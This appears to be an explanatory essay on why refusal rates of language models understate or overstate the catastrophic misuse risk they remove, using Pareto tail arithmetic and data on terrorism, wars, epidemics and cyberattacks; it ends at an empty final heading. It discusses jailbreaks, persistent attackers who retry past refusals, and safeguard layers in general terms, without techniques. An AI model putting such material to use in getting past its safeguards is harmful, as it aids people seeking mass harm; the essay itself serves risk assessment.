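# How much catastrophic misuse risk refusal training removes when a few people cause most of the harm

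## What does refusal training do, and why might its success rate mislead?

Large language models can help with dangerous tasks, such as building a weapon or breaking into a computer network, so developers train them to decline requests judged harmful. This is called refusal training. Developers usually report its success as a refusal rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that the model declines. Recent models from the leading companies often score well above 90%.

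A 99% refusal rate means a 99% cut in expected harm only if each malicious user, meaning someone who wants the model's help to cause serious harm to others, accounts for about the same share of that harm. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 such people try a model in a year and it turns 990 of them away for good. If the ten who get through are a random draw, about 1% of the expected harm remains. But the ten may be the most patient and skilled of the thousand, willing to spend weeks getting past a refusal, and they may account for half of the expected harm. In that case, the model has turned away 99% of malicious users but removed only half of the risk. How closely real malicious users resemble the second case is an empirical question that the refusal rate alone can't answer.

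### How a model learns to refuse

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the refusal training that OpenAI used for its reasoning models o1 and o3. Every training prompt belongs to a safety category, and every category has a written policy. In the first stage, a model receives the prompt and the policy, with an instruction to consult the policy before deciding whether to comply or refuse. A second model filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains on them and the remaining answers, so that the model learns to reason to the decision the policy requires without being shown the policy. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and receives a reward based on whether it refused correctly.

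This scheme is weak because whether the model refuses depends on how much of the user's intent shows in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two prompts that asked for the same calculations about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. It refused one and answered the other in full. A jailbreak is an input that exploits such gaps to get a model to answer a request its training should have led it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works on almost any request. In January 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a draft of voluntary guidelines for developers, described safeguards in general as "often underdeveloped and brittle". Safeguards have improved a good deal since then.

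OpenAI switched with GPT-5, in August 2025, to a training method that scores the answer and gives less weight to the apparent intent of the question. The reward is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A seriously unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a flat refusal gets little, so the model learns to give whatever part of the answer is safe. Yuan and colleagues compared the new method with the old one on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The new method was safer on dual-use prompts, which could have an innocent or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on openly malicious ones. Its remaining failures were also less severe, which a pass-or-fail percentage would not show. As a side effect of the change, developers now tend to count all harmless responses, not just outright refusals.

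### How classifiers differ

Refusal training changes the model itself, while a classifier is a separate system that monitors the model. Anthropic says the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model detect potential misuse, including jailbreak attempts, and stop the main model from responding. When they flag a request about cybersecurity or biology, a less capable model answers it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, notes that classifiers can screen what a user sends and what the model writes back, and that some read the model's internal activations.

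Because this layer sits outside the model, a developer can offer the same model with different protections. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products built on the same model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which covers preparations for its GPT-6 Astra model, lists the layers of protection as trained refusals, classifiers, and offline detection of abuse. A user who gets past the model's refusals may therefore still face a classifier, and then the developer's staff. Most published refusal rates describe only the first layer, so they can understate how much protection the finished product gives. They can also overstate the share of risk that refusals remove.

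### What the percentage counts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how a developer arrives at such a figure. The company sent the model single prompts that clearly broke its usage policy, across 16 policy areas and seven languages, with the production classifiers switched off. The "harmless response rate" is the share of responses that did not facilitate the harm. The rate was 94.67% for the model alone and 99.53% on claude.ai, where standing instructions from Anthropic precede each conversation. The failure rates were therefore 5.3% and 0.5%, an elevenfold difference between two settings of the same model.

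The bare model scored almost two points below Anthropic's previous release, and most of the drop came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case it declined to name an injection dose but explained how to make injecting safer. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly and counted many responses like this as failures. An average over prompts counts such a failure the same as a usable recipe for a nerve agent.

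This way of scoring is the norm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts with a scoring rule. They found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail shares, and only 36 of the 210 distinguish more severe harms from less severe ones. Raw refusal rates also treat every category of harm as equally common. As a correction they propose multiplying the failure rate by how often such requests occur in real use:

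calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of requests for hateful content. Despite these similar rates, the expected failures differ roughly six-fold, at about 1 and 7 per 100,000 queries, after weighting by how common each kind of request is in a large collection of real chatbot conversations. For catastrophic misuse, though, weighting by prevalence without also multiplying by severity would make the risk look negligible, because requests for help with a mass-casualty weapon are presumably very rare.

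The refusal rate also doesn't measure the share of people who are stopped, because one person can send hundreds of requests. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the benchmarks they reviewed test only isolated, single exchanges. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a user who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a model may keep refusing on one topic however often someone asks, and a user may learn from each refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test that comes closer to measuring people, in which an automated attacker gets n attempts and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help on all n.

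The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of unit. On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and its successor Astra refused 91.5%. This is good evidence that Astra is harder to jailbreak, but the rates are nearly useless for estimating how many malicious users either model turns away, because the prompts were not sampled from malicious users. OpenAI warns that results on deliberately adversarial prompts do not represent ordinary traffic. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that attacks by hired or automated testers can measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

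### Heavy tails, and three kinds of concentration

Wealth is heavy-tailed, which means that rare, very large values make up much of the total. If a billionaire joins a room of a thousand people of ordinary means, that one person owns most of the wealth in the room. Adding the tallest person in the country would hardly change the room's total height, because nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult.

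The tail index, written a, measures how heavy the tail is. In the upper range of wealth, the chance that a person owns more than x falls roughly as x to the power of −a, so doubling the threshold divides the number of people above it by about 2ᵃ. If a is 2, the number of people who own more than $20 million is a quarter of the number who own more than $10 million. If a is 1.2, it is about 44%, because the tail thins out much more slowly. If a quantity follows this rule over its whole range (a Pareto distribution), the top fraction p holds p^(1 − 1/a) of the total. The richest 1% then hold 10% of all wealth when a is 2 and about 46% when a is 1.2. When a is 1 or lower, the theoretical average is infinite, so the average of past cases keeps jumping as new record-sized cases arrive and is a poor guide to future ones.

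Deaths per attack can follow the same pattern, as they appear to do in terrorism. But harm per event can be heavy-tailed even if a different first-time perpetrator is behind every event. Offending can also be concentrated without any one offense mattering much, as when a small group of shoplifters commits most of a town's thefts. Persistence describes how users behave when a model refuses them. Most may give up after a try or two while a few carry on for days, and those few need not be dangerous, since some will be security testers and some merely curious.

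The ten users in the opening example would cause half of the harm only if they were both persistent and able to do great damage. Statistics on repeat offenders don't show that these traits go together, and neither does a heavy tail in deaths per attack. The relevant quantities are the number of determined actors, meaning malicious users who will spend much time, money or skill on getting past obstacles, and the harm each could do with the model's help.

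### Why only added harm counts

Uplift is the amount by which a model increases a person's chance of causing harm. Anthropic uses the word in nearly this sense, to mean help towards serious harm that malicious actors could not have got from other sources, such as a search engine. If someone has a 20% chance of carrying out an attack without the model and a 25% chance with it, a refusal removes at most five percentage points of risk.

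The U.S. AI Safety Institute limits its guidelines to this added, or marginal, risk. It points out that serious harm usually requires a chain of tasks, and that a model may help with only some of them. Attackers may already have tools that suit them better, and controls on physical materials may matter more to whether an attack succeeds than anything a developer does.

The people best able to get past a refusal may be the ones who need the model least. A trained virologist gains little from an explanation of standard laboratory methods. Anthropic judges that Fable 5.1's underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it cannot replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. If that is right, the uplift in this field goes largely to people of moderate skill, and the risk that remains despite refusals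 depends on how many of them are also persistent. Refusals may remove less risk in cybersecurity, because Anthropic expects the uplift there to be valuable to many adversaries, including those who could profit from attacks, and so expects them to work to get around its safeguards.

### Which kind of misuse

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguishes two kinds of AI misuse. In the first, people who are now weak gain capabilities that greatly increase the harm they can do, and the people defending against them don't gain enough to match. The usual example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a biological weapon it lacks the skill to design now. In the second, people who are already powerful, such as a head of government or the chief executive of an AI company, use AI to gain far more power over everyone else.

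The puzzle about refusal rates applies to the first threat. Refusals work differently against the second because they stop only people who have to go through the developer's safeguards. A chief executive, or a government in control of the company, can authorise the use of a model without those safeguards. Refusals may still hinder them if company rules make an unrestricted model hard to obtain, but that depends on security against insiders and on outside scrutiny, which a refusal rate does not measure.

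## How does risk change with the share of malicious users a model assists?

For people who have to go through a developer's safeguards, a short calculation shows how the remaining risk depends on the share of malicious users a model assists. The example below is original and uses invented numbers, so it is not an estimate of real misuse.

### Counting people by the harm they would do

Let hᵢ be the expected harm that malicious user i would add if the model helped. It is zero for someone who could do as much harm without the model. Let gᵢ be the probability that this person gets the help within the number of attempts they are willing to make.

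*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits the risk from cyberattacks into the number of actors, the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per attack. For a single attacker, the expected harm is the product of the last three, and hᵢ is the amount by which the model's help raises that product.

If the model helped everyone, the added harm would be the sum of all the hᵢ. With safeguards in place, the expected harm is the sum of gᵢ × hᵢ. The fraction of risk left is therefore

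R = Σ gᵢhᵢ / Σ hᵢ

This is an average of the gᵢ, weighted by the harm each person would do. The assisted share, the fraction of malicious users who get the help they wanted, is the unweighted average of the gᵢ, so even knowing it exactly is not enough to calculate R.

To see how far apart the two averages can be, divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the number of users, which gives mean(g × h) / mean(h). The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. So

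R = mean(g) × [1 + Cov(g, h) / (mean(g) × mean(h))]

The bracketed term is a correction factor on the assisted share. If the most harmful users are as likely as anyone else to get through, the covariance is zero and the factor is 1. In that case, a model that turns away 99% of malicious users removes 99% of the expected harm, however unequal the harms are. The factor is above 1 if the most harmful users are more likely than others to get through, and below 1 if they are less likely.

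### Ten determined actors among a thousand

Suppose 990 casual users would each do 1 unit of harm with the model's help, and the model refuses them 99% of the time. Another ten users are determined and would each do 1,000 units. They try to get around the model's refusals, which stop them only 20% of the time.

On average, the model assists 9.9 casual users and 8 determined actors. That is 17.9 of the 1,000 malicious users, so it refuses 98.2% of them. The total potential harm is 990 + 10,000 = 10,990 units. Of this, 9.9 + 8,000 = 8,009.9 units remain, so the model removes 27% of the risk and leaves 73%. The correction factor is 73% / 1.79%, or about 41.

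The table keeps the same thousand people and changes only how often the model refuses them.

| Casual users refused | Determined actors refused | All malicious users refused | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20% | 98.2% | 27% |
| 99.9% | 20% | 99.1% | 27% |
| 99% | 50% | 98.5% | 54% |
| 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 90.1% | 99% |

Cutting failures with casual users tenfold raises the overall rate from 98.2% to 99.1% but removes less than 0.1 percentage points of risk. Stopping half of the determined actors instead of a fifth barely changes the overall rate but doubles the risk removed. A developer choosing between these improvements by the overall rate would therefore pick the one that removes less risk.

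In the fourth row, harms are as unequal as in the first, but the model refuses everyone equally often, and the proportion holds. It would also hold if the ten were just as persistent but could each do only 1 unit of harm.

Between these extremes, the share of risk that refusals remove depends heavily on how much harm the ten determined actors can do. If each could do 100 units of harm instead of 1,000, the refusals in the first row would remove 59% of the risk. At 10 units each, they would remove 92%, and the overall refusal rate would be a tolerable guide to the share of risk removed.

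### What the tail index sets

The correction factor can also take the form

1 + r × CV(g) × CV(h)

Here r is the correlation between getting through and doing harm, which lies between −1 and 1. CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. In the first row of the table, r is 1, CV(g) is about 4.4 and CV(h) is about 9.0, which gives 41 again. A heavy tail raises CV(h), which magnifies the effect of any correlation but has no effect when r is 0.

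For a Pareto distribution it is possible to say exactly how bad things can get. Suppose the model assists a fraction q of malicious users, and by bad luck or bad design they are precisely the most harmful ones. If m is the smallest harm anyone would do, the fraction of people above some level x is (x/m)^(−a), and those people account for (x/m)^(1−a) of all the harm. Setting the first expression equal to q and eliminating x gives the share of harm that remains, which follows the same formula as the wealth of the richest:

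R = q^(1 − 1/a)

The survey *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives this formula in the same way, using an exponent α equal to a + 1. In the most favourable case, the model assists only the least harmful fraction q of malicious users, and 1 − (1 − q)^(1 − 1/a) of the risk remains. If a model assists 1% of malicious users, the remaining risk is as follows.

| Tail index a | Least harmful 1% get through | Random 1% get through | Most harmful 1% get through |
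|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7% | 1% | 5% |
| 1.4 | 0.3% | 1% | 27% |
| 1.1 | 0.09% | 1% | 66% |

When the tail index of serious harm is 3, knowing that a model stops 99% of malicious users is enough to be fairly sure that it removes at least 95% of the risk. When the tail index is 1.1, a model that stops 99% of them could remove almost all of the risk or barely a third of it. The measured tail index therefore determines how much it matters which malicious users get through, but it doesn't show which ones do.

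The middle column averages over many repetitions, so it doesn't show how much the outcome varies from year to year. If each of the thousand users in the earlier example, casual or determined, has a 1% chance of getting through, then in about 90% of years none of the ten determined actors succeeds, and about 0.1% of the risk materialises. In the other 10%, at least one succeeds, and 9% or more of the risk materialises. A developer could see several good years in a row and conclude that its safeguards were ten times better than they are.

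### Why the ratio fails at a tail index of 1

The formula doesn't apply when a is 1 or lower. The theoretical average and the expected harm from the top 1% are then both infinite, so their ratio is undefined.

Any real group of people is finite, so the total harm they cause is finite too, but it then depends mostly on the one or two largest harms. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* shows that the largest of n values grows roughly as n^(1/a), where a is the tail index. At a = 2, ten times as many users makes the largest harm about three times as big. At a = 0.8, it becomes about 18 times as big, so the largest harm grows faster than the number of people, and one person can cause more harm than everyone else combined. American surnames have a tail index of about 0.94, and about 75% of Americans have one of the most common 1% of surnames, whereas nearly everyone would in an infinite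 population with that index.

Harm has a ceiling, since no attack can kill more people than are alive. A ceiling makes the ratio well defined again, but its value then depends on where the ceiling is. At a = 1, the top 1% of users account for two thirds of the total harm if the worst possible harm is a million times the smallest, and 78% if it is a billion times the smallest. The ceiling still matters when a is slightly above 1. At a = 1.1, a limit of a million times the smallest harm lowers the worst case in the table from 66% to 54%. Estimates in this range therefore depend on a judgement about the worst possible event.

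### Which way the correlation runs

The share of risk that refusals remove can also exceed the refusal rate. In the last row of the first table, the model assists one casual user in ten but almost none of the determined actors, and it removes 99% of the risk with a refusal rate of 90%. This happens if the model is strictest about the worst requests.

To some extent, models do refuse dangerous requests more often than borderline ones. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested whether four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta could predict their own refusals, using 300 requests and their paraphrases on ten sensitive topics at five levels of harm. The models refused 0.3% of the borderline requests and 57% of the ones that Gondil classed as likely harmful. An average over both levels would understate the protection against the more dangerous requests.

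Unsafe answers also vary in severity. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, Yuan and colleagues found that 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained with its newer, answer-scoring method. Even if both models had given unsafe answers equally often, GPT-5 Thinking would have given only about a third as many with moderate or high harm. Assistance is a matter of degree, so a half-useful answer leads to only part of hᵢ.

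One way to report this risk is to measure how often a model complies and how harmful its compliant responses are, then multiply the two. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, uses a filter to sort responses to hazardous queries into refusals, empty responses and compliance. It scores the compliant responses for harm and calculates expected harm as the compliance rate times their average severity. A more cautious version counts only explicit refusals as protection and treats empty responses as if they were of average severity. Outsiders would learn much more if a developer published the compliance rate, average severity and expected harm than if it published only a refusal rate.

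But these results are all about requests, and h and g are properties of people. Someone with a terrible request may face a much stricter model and still succeed more often by trying more times. Suppose a casual user asks for something mildly harmful that the model refuses 95% of the time, and gives up after two attempts. A determined actor asks for something far worse, which the model refuses 99.9% of the time, and makes 200 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the casual user has about a 10% chance of success and the determined actor about 18%. The model was fifty times less likely to grant each of the determined actor's requests, but the correlation is still in the wrong direction, because the more dangerous user is more likely to get help. Its sign therefore depends on how much stricter the model is about grave requests relative to how much longer dangerous people keep trying, and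 on why persistence varies so much between users.

Skill complicates this further, because it affects both who can get past safeguards and who could use the answer. *Who Should We Fear More*, a paper on biological risk, treats a biological attack as a chain of steps that the attacker must complete. In its model, the power of actors follows a power law, so weak actors far outnumber strong ones. A powerful actor is still the more likely perpetrator, because weak actors nearly always fail at some step. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source of an attack.

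The number of steps in a harmful task can determine whether strong or weak actors account for most of the expected successes. If one strong actor has a 90% chance of completing each step and 1,000 weak actors each have a 30% chance, the strong actor accounts for about 98% of expected successes on a ten-step task. On a three-step task, the weak actors account for about 97%.

An AI model that reliably handled several steps would shorten the chain in the same way. Most of the added harm would then come from a large number of less skilled people. If they are also easier to discourage, refusals would remove a large share of that harm. But if the model's help is useful only to someone who can already do most of the work, hᵢ is large only for a few capable people, who are presumably harder to stop. The evidence from cybersecurity doesn't settle which case is more realistic. *Toward Quantitative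 Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* finds no uniform pattern in whether AI helps weaker or stronger attackers more, and it recommends against basing decisions on the exact numbers from its nine models because they are tentative.

### When one success is enough

So far the harms have simply added up, so that stopping one of two equally dangerous people halves the risk. Some catastrophes are not like that. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that when many actors have access to a sufficiently powerful technology, it takes only one of them to cause devastation. What matters then is the chance that at least one succeeds. If n people get the model's help and each independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, that chance is

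1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the chance of a catastrophe is 99.996% when the model assists a thousand malicious users, 63% when it assists 100, about 10% when it assists ten, and 1% when it assists one. A developer that refused half of the thousand would still leave the chance above 99%, and one that refused 90% would leave it at 63%. Raising the share refused from 90% to 99% reduces the chance by more percentage points than refusing the first 90% does.

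How much refusals reduce the risk depends on p × n, the expected number of catastrophes, where n is the number of malicious users the model assists and p is the chance that each one causes a catastrophe. When p × n is well below 1, it almost equals the chance of at least one catastrophe, so the risk is roughly proportional to the number of users assisted. If p is one in 100,000, assisting a thousand people creates a risk of about 1% and assisting a hundred creates a risk of about 0.1%, so refusing 90% of them removes about 90% of the risk. The first refusals barely reduce the risk only when several catastrophes would be expected without any refusals. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely over the period, even with no refusals, should expect refusals to reduce the risk roughly in proportion to the share of malicious users refused.

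The value of refusals also depends on whether a second catastrophe would add to the harm. In the example with p at 1%, the expected number of catastrophes falls from ten to one to 0.1, in proportion to the number of people assisted. If each catastrophe killed a million people and left others still at risk, the first 90% reduction in people assisted would save nine million lives on average. That reduction looks useless only if later catastrophes would add no harm to the first.

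The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an earlier form of this argument about technology in general in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act to destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them. He reasons that human motives vary so much that any randomly chosen person has some small chance of belonging to this group. By the law of large numbers, if enough people gain the power to cause mass destruction, some of them will almost certainly use it. The danger comes from people who are in the residual and also have that power. Refusals can reduce their number by keeping some people in the residual from gaining the power, even though refusals don't change anyone's motives.

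Two of Bostrom's thought experiments illustrate the two ways of counting harm. In "easy nukes", an ordinary person can build a bomb that destroys a city. Devastating civilisation takes hundreds of such attackers, so stopping each one saves a city. In "moderately easy bio-doom", five semi-skilled people working for a year can make a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, so stopping all but one of the groups would achieve almost nothing.

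### What independence assumes

The formula assumes that each person's success is independent of everyone else's. In practice, many people can use the same jailbreak, and one discovery about what a model's help is useful for can change the odds for all of them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) treats this kind of independence as something a developer would have to argue for. It discusses jailbreaks that spread from one AI system to another, and suggests developers could claim that the systems have uncorrelated weaknesses, so a single jailbreak is unlikely to work on many of them.

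For the same average p, links between people's chances make it less likely that at least one succeeds and more likely that several do. They also flatten the curve. Suppose nobody knows whether a model's help is good enough to matter, and p is equally likely to be 2% for everyone or zero for everyone. The average is still 1%, but a thousand assisted people now pose a 50% risk, a hundred pose a 43% risk and ten pose a 9% risk. Turning away the first 90% of the thousand lowers the risk by only seven percentage points, because there was no risk to remove if p is zero, and at least one of the remaining hundred would probably succeed if p is 2%.

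Bostrom suggests that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to use a technology to devastate civilisation, would lower the risk from such technologies by perhaps 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive a future technology will be, so he treats the number of attackers needed as uncertain by several orders of magnitude, with each order about equally likely. Suppose there are 10,000 willing attackers and the number needed could be anything from one to 10,000. Halving the group removes 0.3 of the four orders of magnitude, and so about 7.5% of the risk. By the same arithmetic, a 99% cut removes half of the risk and a 99.9% cut removes three quarters. This is discouraging for refusals, even if the most harmful users are no more persistent than others. However, the result depends on treating each order of magnitude as equally likely, which is an expression of ignorance and not something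 anyone has measured.

In response to Bostrom, Milan Ćirković proposes shrinking the residual through deradicalisation. Bostrom thinks such a programme would have to reach nearly everyone in the residual to make a large difference. He is more hopeful about the early years of a dangerous technology, when only people with specialist training and equipment can use it. Screening applicants to the relevant laboratories more closely could then meaningfully reduce the risk. Refusals may work best in the same period, because the group of capable people is still small.

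People also differ in p. John Sotos (2017) notes in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* that, for a given average p, any variation between people lowers the chance that civilisation survives. In the extreme case, one capable person is certain to act, perhaps because they acquired the skill for that purpose, and turning away everyone who is wavering would not help.

Sotos also models how long civilisation would survive, and partial protection looks better on this measure. If E people each have a probability P per year of ending civilisation, the chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(E × y), and the median survival time is about 0.7 / (E × P), so halving E doubles the median. As a stand-in for E, he counted authors with at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000. If each of them could end civilisation and had a one-in-ten-million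 chance per year of doing so, the median would be about 39 years.

Because E is in the denominator, stopping 90% of the capable people multiplies the median time to a catastrophe by ten, even if one remains almost certain in the long run. If the 1% in the earlier example is a yearly chance, the median wait is 25 days with a thousand assisted people, about eight months with a hundred and about seven years with ten. Bostrom accepts that a short delay can help even if every dangerous technology eventually arrives, because protective technologies or other countermeasures may arrive first. Eight months is probably too short to develop and distribute a vaccine against a new pathogen, but seven years might be enough.

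## How concentrated is serious harm among people and events?

How much risk can remain despite refusals depends on how unevenly serious harm is distributed, and on whether the people who could do the most harm are also the hardest to stop with refusals. The best data on how much attacks differ in size come from terrorism, because databases list the deaths in each attack since 1968. Criminologists have instead measured the number of offences per person, by following whole generations through police and court records.

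### Deaths per terrorist attack

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) uses a database of more than 28,000 attacks between 1968 and June 2006. Each entry covers one target in one city on one day, so the attacks of 11 September 2001 count as three. The database includes 9,101 attacks that killed at least one person, with an average of just over four deaths each. The 11 September attack on New York killed 2,749 people, about 7% of all the deaths in the data.

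A power law usually describes only the upper part of a distribution, so Clauset and colleagues had to estimate where the tail begins. For each possible threshold, they found the exponent that made the observed death tolls most likely and measured the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data. They kept the threshold for which that gap was smallest. The tail started at 12 deaths and contained 547 attacks, with an exponent of 2.38. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset and Wiegel, 2009) gives an exponent of 2.4 ± 0.2 for attacks with at least 10 deaths, based on 13,274 fatal attacks.

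That exponent, 2.4, describes the chance of a toll of exactly x deaths, and it is always one higher than the tail index. The tail index is therefore about 1.4, with a range of 1.2 to 1.6. Among attacks with at least ten deaths, the deadliest 1% would account for about 27% of the deaths, or between 18% and 46% across that range. Mistaking 2.4 for the tail index would give 7% and make terrorism seem much less concentrated than it is.

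The index also depends on which attacks are in the sample. When Clauset and colleagues fitted two-year periods separately, the tail index was around 1 until 1998 and around 1.5 afterwards, when the database began to include many more domestic attacks. For deaths and injuries combined, the index was about 1.0 in industrialised countries and 1.5 elsewhere. In an earlier paper, *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, Clauset and Young found a wider gap between the G7 countries (0.7) and the rest of the world (1.5). The difference matters because the worst-case share has no fixed value at an index of 1 or below.

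Chemical and biological attacks had the heaviest estimated tail of any weapon type, with an index of about 0.5. But the data are too weak to support that estimate, because the sample included only 19 such attacks, and Clauset and colleagues warn that the database overstates the casualties of the largest, the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway.

### Whether a power law is the right curve

The 2007 study rejected the log-normal, a rival curve in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. But a stricter comparison by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, found that the power law, the log-normal and a third curve, the stretched exponential, all fit the terrorism data acceptably. They rated the support for a power law as "moderate". All three curves allow for very large attacks, but the log-normal and the stretched exponential eventually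 fall faster than any power law as the death toll rises.

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012), Clauset and Woodard therefore used all three curves to estimate how surprising 9/11 was. They removed the New York attack from the data and drew thousands of random samples from the rest. They then fitted the curves to each sample and calculated the chance that at least one attack in 1968–2007 would kill 2,749 people or more. The next largest attack in the data, in the Iraqi town of Sinjar in 2007, killed about 500.

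| Curve for the tail | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval | Forecast for 2012–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law from 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% | 46% |
| Power law, threshold estimated | 35% | 18–67% | none made |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% | 31% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% | 19% |

On each of these curves, 9/11 was unlikely but not an outlier. The forecasts in the last column assume 2,000 fatal attacks a year, as in 2007. With 400 a year, the forecast range falls from 19–46% to 4–12%. So even with a heavy tail, removing four fifths of attacks at random would remove roughly three quarters of the chance of a catastrophic one.

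In one of the replies published as *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013), Cui, Rohe and Zhang tested the method on simulated data for which they knew the true probability. In two of six set-ups, intervals that should have contained the true probability 90% of the time did so only 64% and 71% of the time. In one of those two, the method tended to estimate tails that were too heavy.

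Gill objected to treating 40 years of attacks as draws from one unchanging distribution, because whole movements had come and gone in that time. He also plotted four other terrorism datasets and found that their shapes differed too much for a single curve to fit them all. White doubted that history is much of a guide to rare human acts. Three American presidents were assassinated between 1865 and 1901. A forecaster in 1902 extrapolating from the previous 40 years would have expected five more in the twentieth century, but there was one.

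These are good reasons to distrust the exact percentages, but the heavy tail itself looks solid. *Spatio-temporal extreme event modeling of terror insurgencies* (2021) also finds it in a separate database, with similar shapes for Iraq and Afghanistan on one hand and India, Pakistan and Colombia on the other. Newer work tends to model the process as changing over time. *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process* (2026) does this with daily deaths from terrorism and describes 9/11 as an extremely large outlier.

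The choice of curve starts to matter a lot for attacks larger than any on record. With a tail index of 1.4, an attack that kills a million people is about one four-thousandth as likely as one on the scale of 9/11, and a log-normal curve would make it rarer still. Neither estimate is reliable, because nearly all the attacks in the data used explosives or firearms, whose harm doesn't spread from person to person as a disease can.

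### Why some attacks are so much larger

Knowing why the tail is heavy would give some idea of how AI might change it. Clauset and Wiegel discuss two possible explanations. In the first, which Clauset and colleagues proposed as a "toy model", the potential severity of an attack grows exponentially with planning time, while the chance that the plot survives falls exponentially, because the plotters may give up or be found by police.

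Two exponentials of this kind combine into a power law. In an invented example, severity doubles with each month of planning and 38% of plots survive each month. Attacks twice as severe are therefore 38% as common, which corresponds to a tail index of 1.4. If an AI model let plotters reach the same severity in half the time, and the police were no faster, the index would fall to 0.7. Better detection would raise it again. On this account, a tail index estimated from past attacks depends on how hard planning was and how good the police were, and AI could change both.

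In the second explanation, from Johnson and colleagues, terrorist cells merge and fall apart at random, every cell is equally likely to attack, and the number of deaths is proportional to the cell's size. Clauset and Wiegel showed that a family of such models gives an exponent of 2.5, close to the measured 2.4, however the cells break up. If this explanation is right, the largest attacks come from the largest groups, and an AI model that could do the work of missing colleagues would weaken the link between a group's size and the harm it can do. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and the data on death tolls fit both.

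### Wars, epidemics and cyberattacks

Harm from wars is more concentrated than harm from terrorism. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman fitted a power law to 115 wars between 1816 and 1980, measured by battle deaths relative to the populations involved. Their exponent implies a tail index of about 0.7. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), by Nassim Nicholas Taleb, gives a shape parameter of 1.59 for war casualties. The tail index is the reciprocal of this, about 0.63.

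Deaths from epidemics seem similarly concentrated. In *Tail risk of contagious diseases* (2020), Taleb and Pasquale Cirillo studied the death tolls of major epidemics over about 2,500 years and found a tail so heavy that the theoretical average is infinite. This is much stronger evidence about what a pathogen can do once it spreads than about attackers, because nearly all the epidemics in the data were natural and attackers would first have to obtain or make such a pathogen.

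For cyberattacks, the size of data breaches is easier to study than financial losses, which victims often keep quiet. Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette, in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2010), estimated a tail index of about 0.7 for the number of personal records lost per incident. Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest, in *Hype and Heavy Tails* (2016), found that a log-normal distribution described breach sizes well, so there is a dispute over the distribution here much like the one over terrorism. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) models ordinary and extreme incidents separately. It uses "tail index" for the shape parameter, so a larger value means a heavier tail, and its figures can't be compared with those in other papers without checking how each defines the term.

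The number of records lost in a cyberattack is a poor measure of the damage. NotPetya, in 2017, was probably the costliest cyberattack on record, yet it wiped computers and stole little. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion, and the American and British governments blamed the Russian military. Ransomware is concentrated in another way. A few developers often supply the software that many separate criminals use, so stopping one developer could prevent far more harm than stopping one customer.

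### Offences per person

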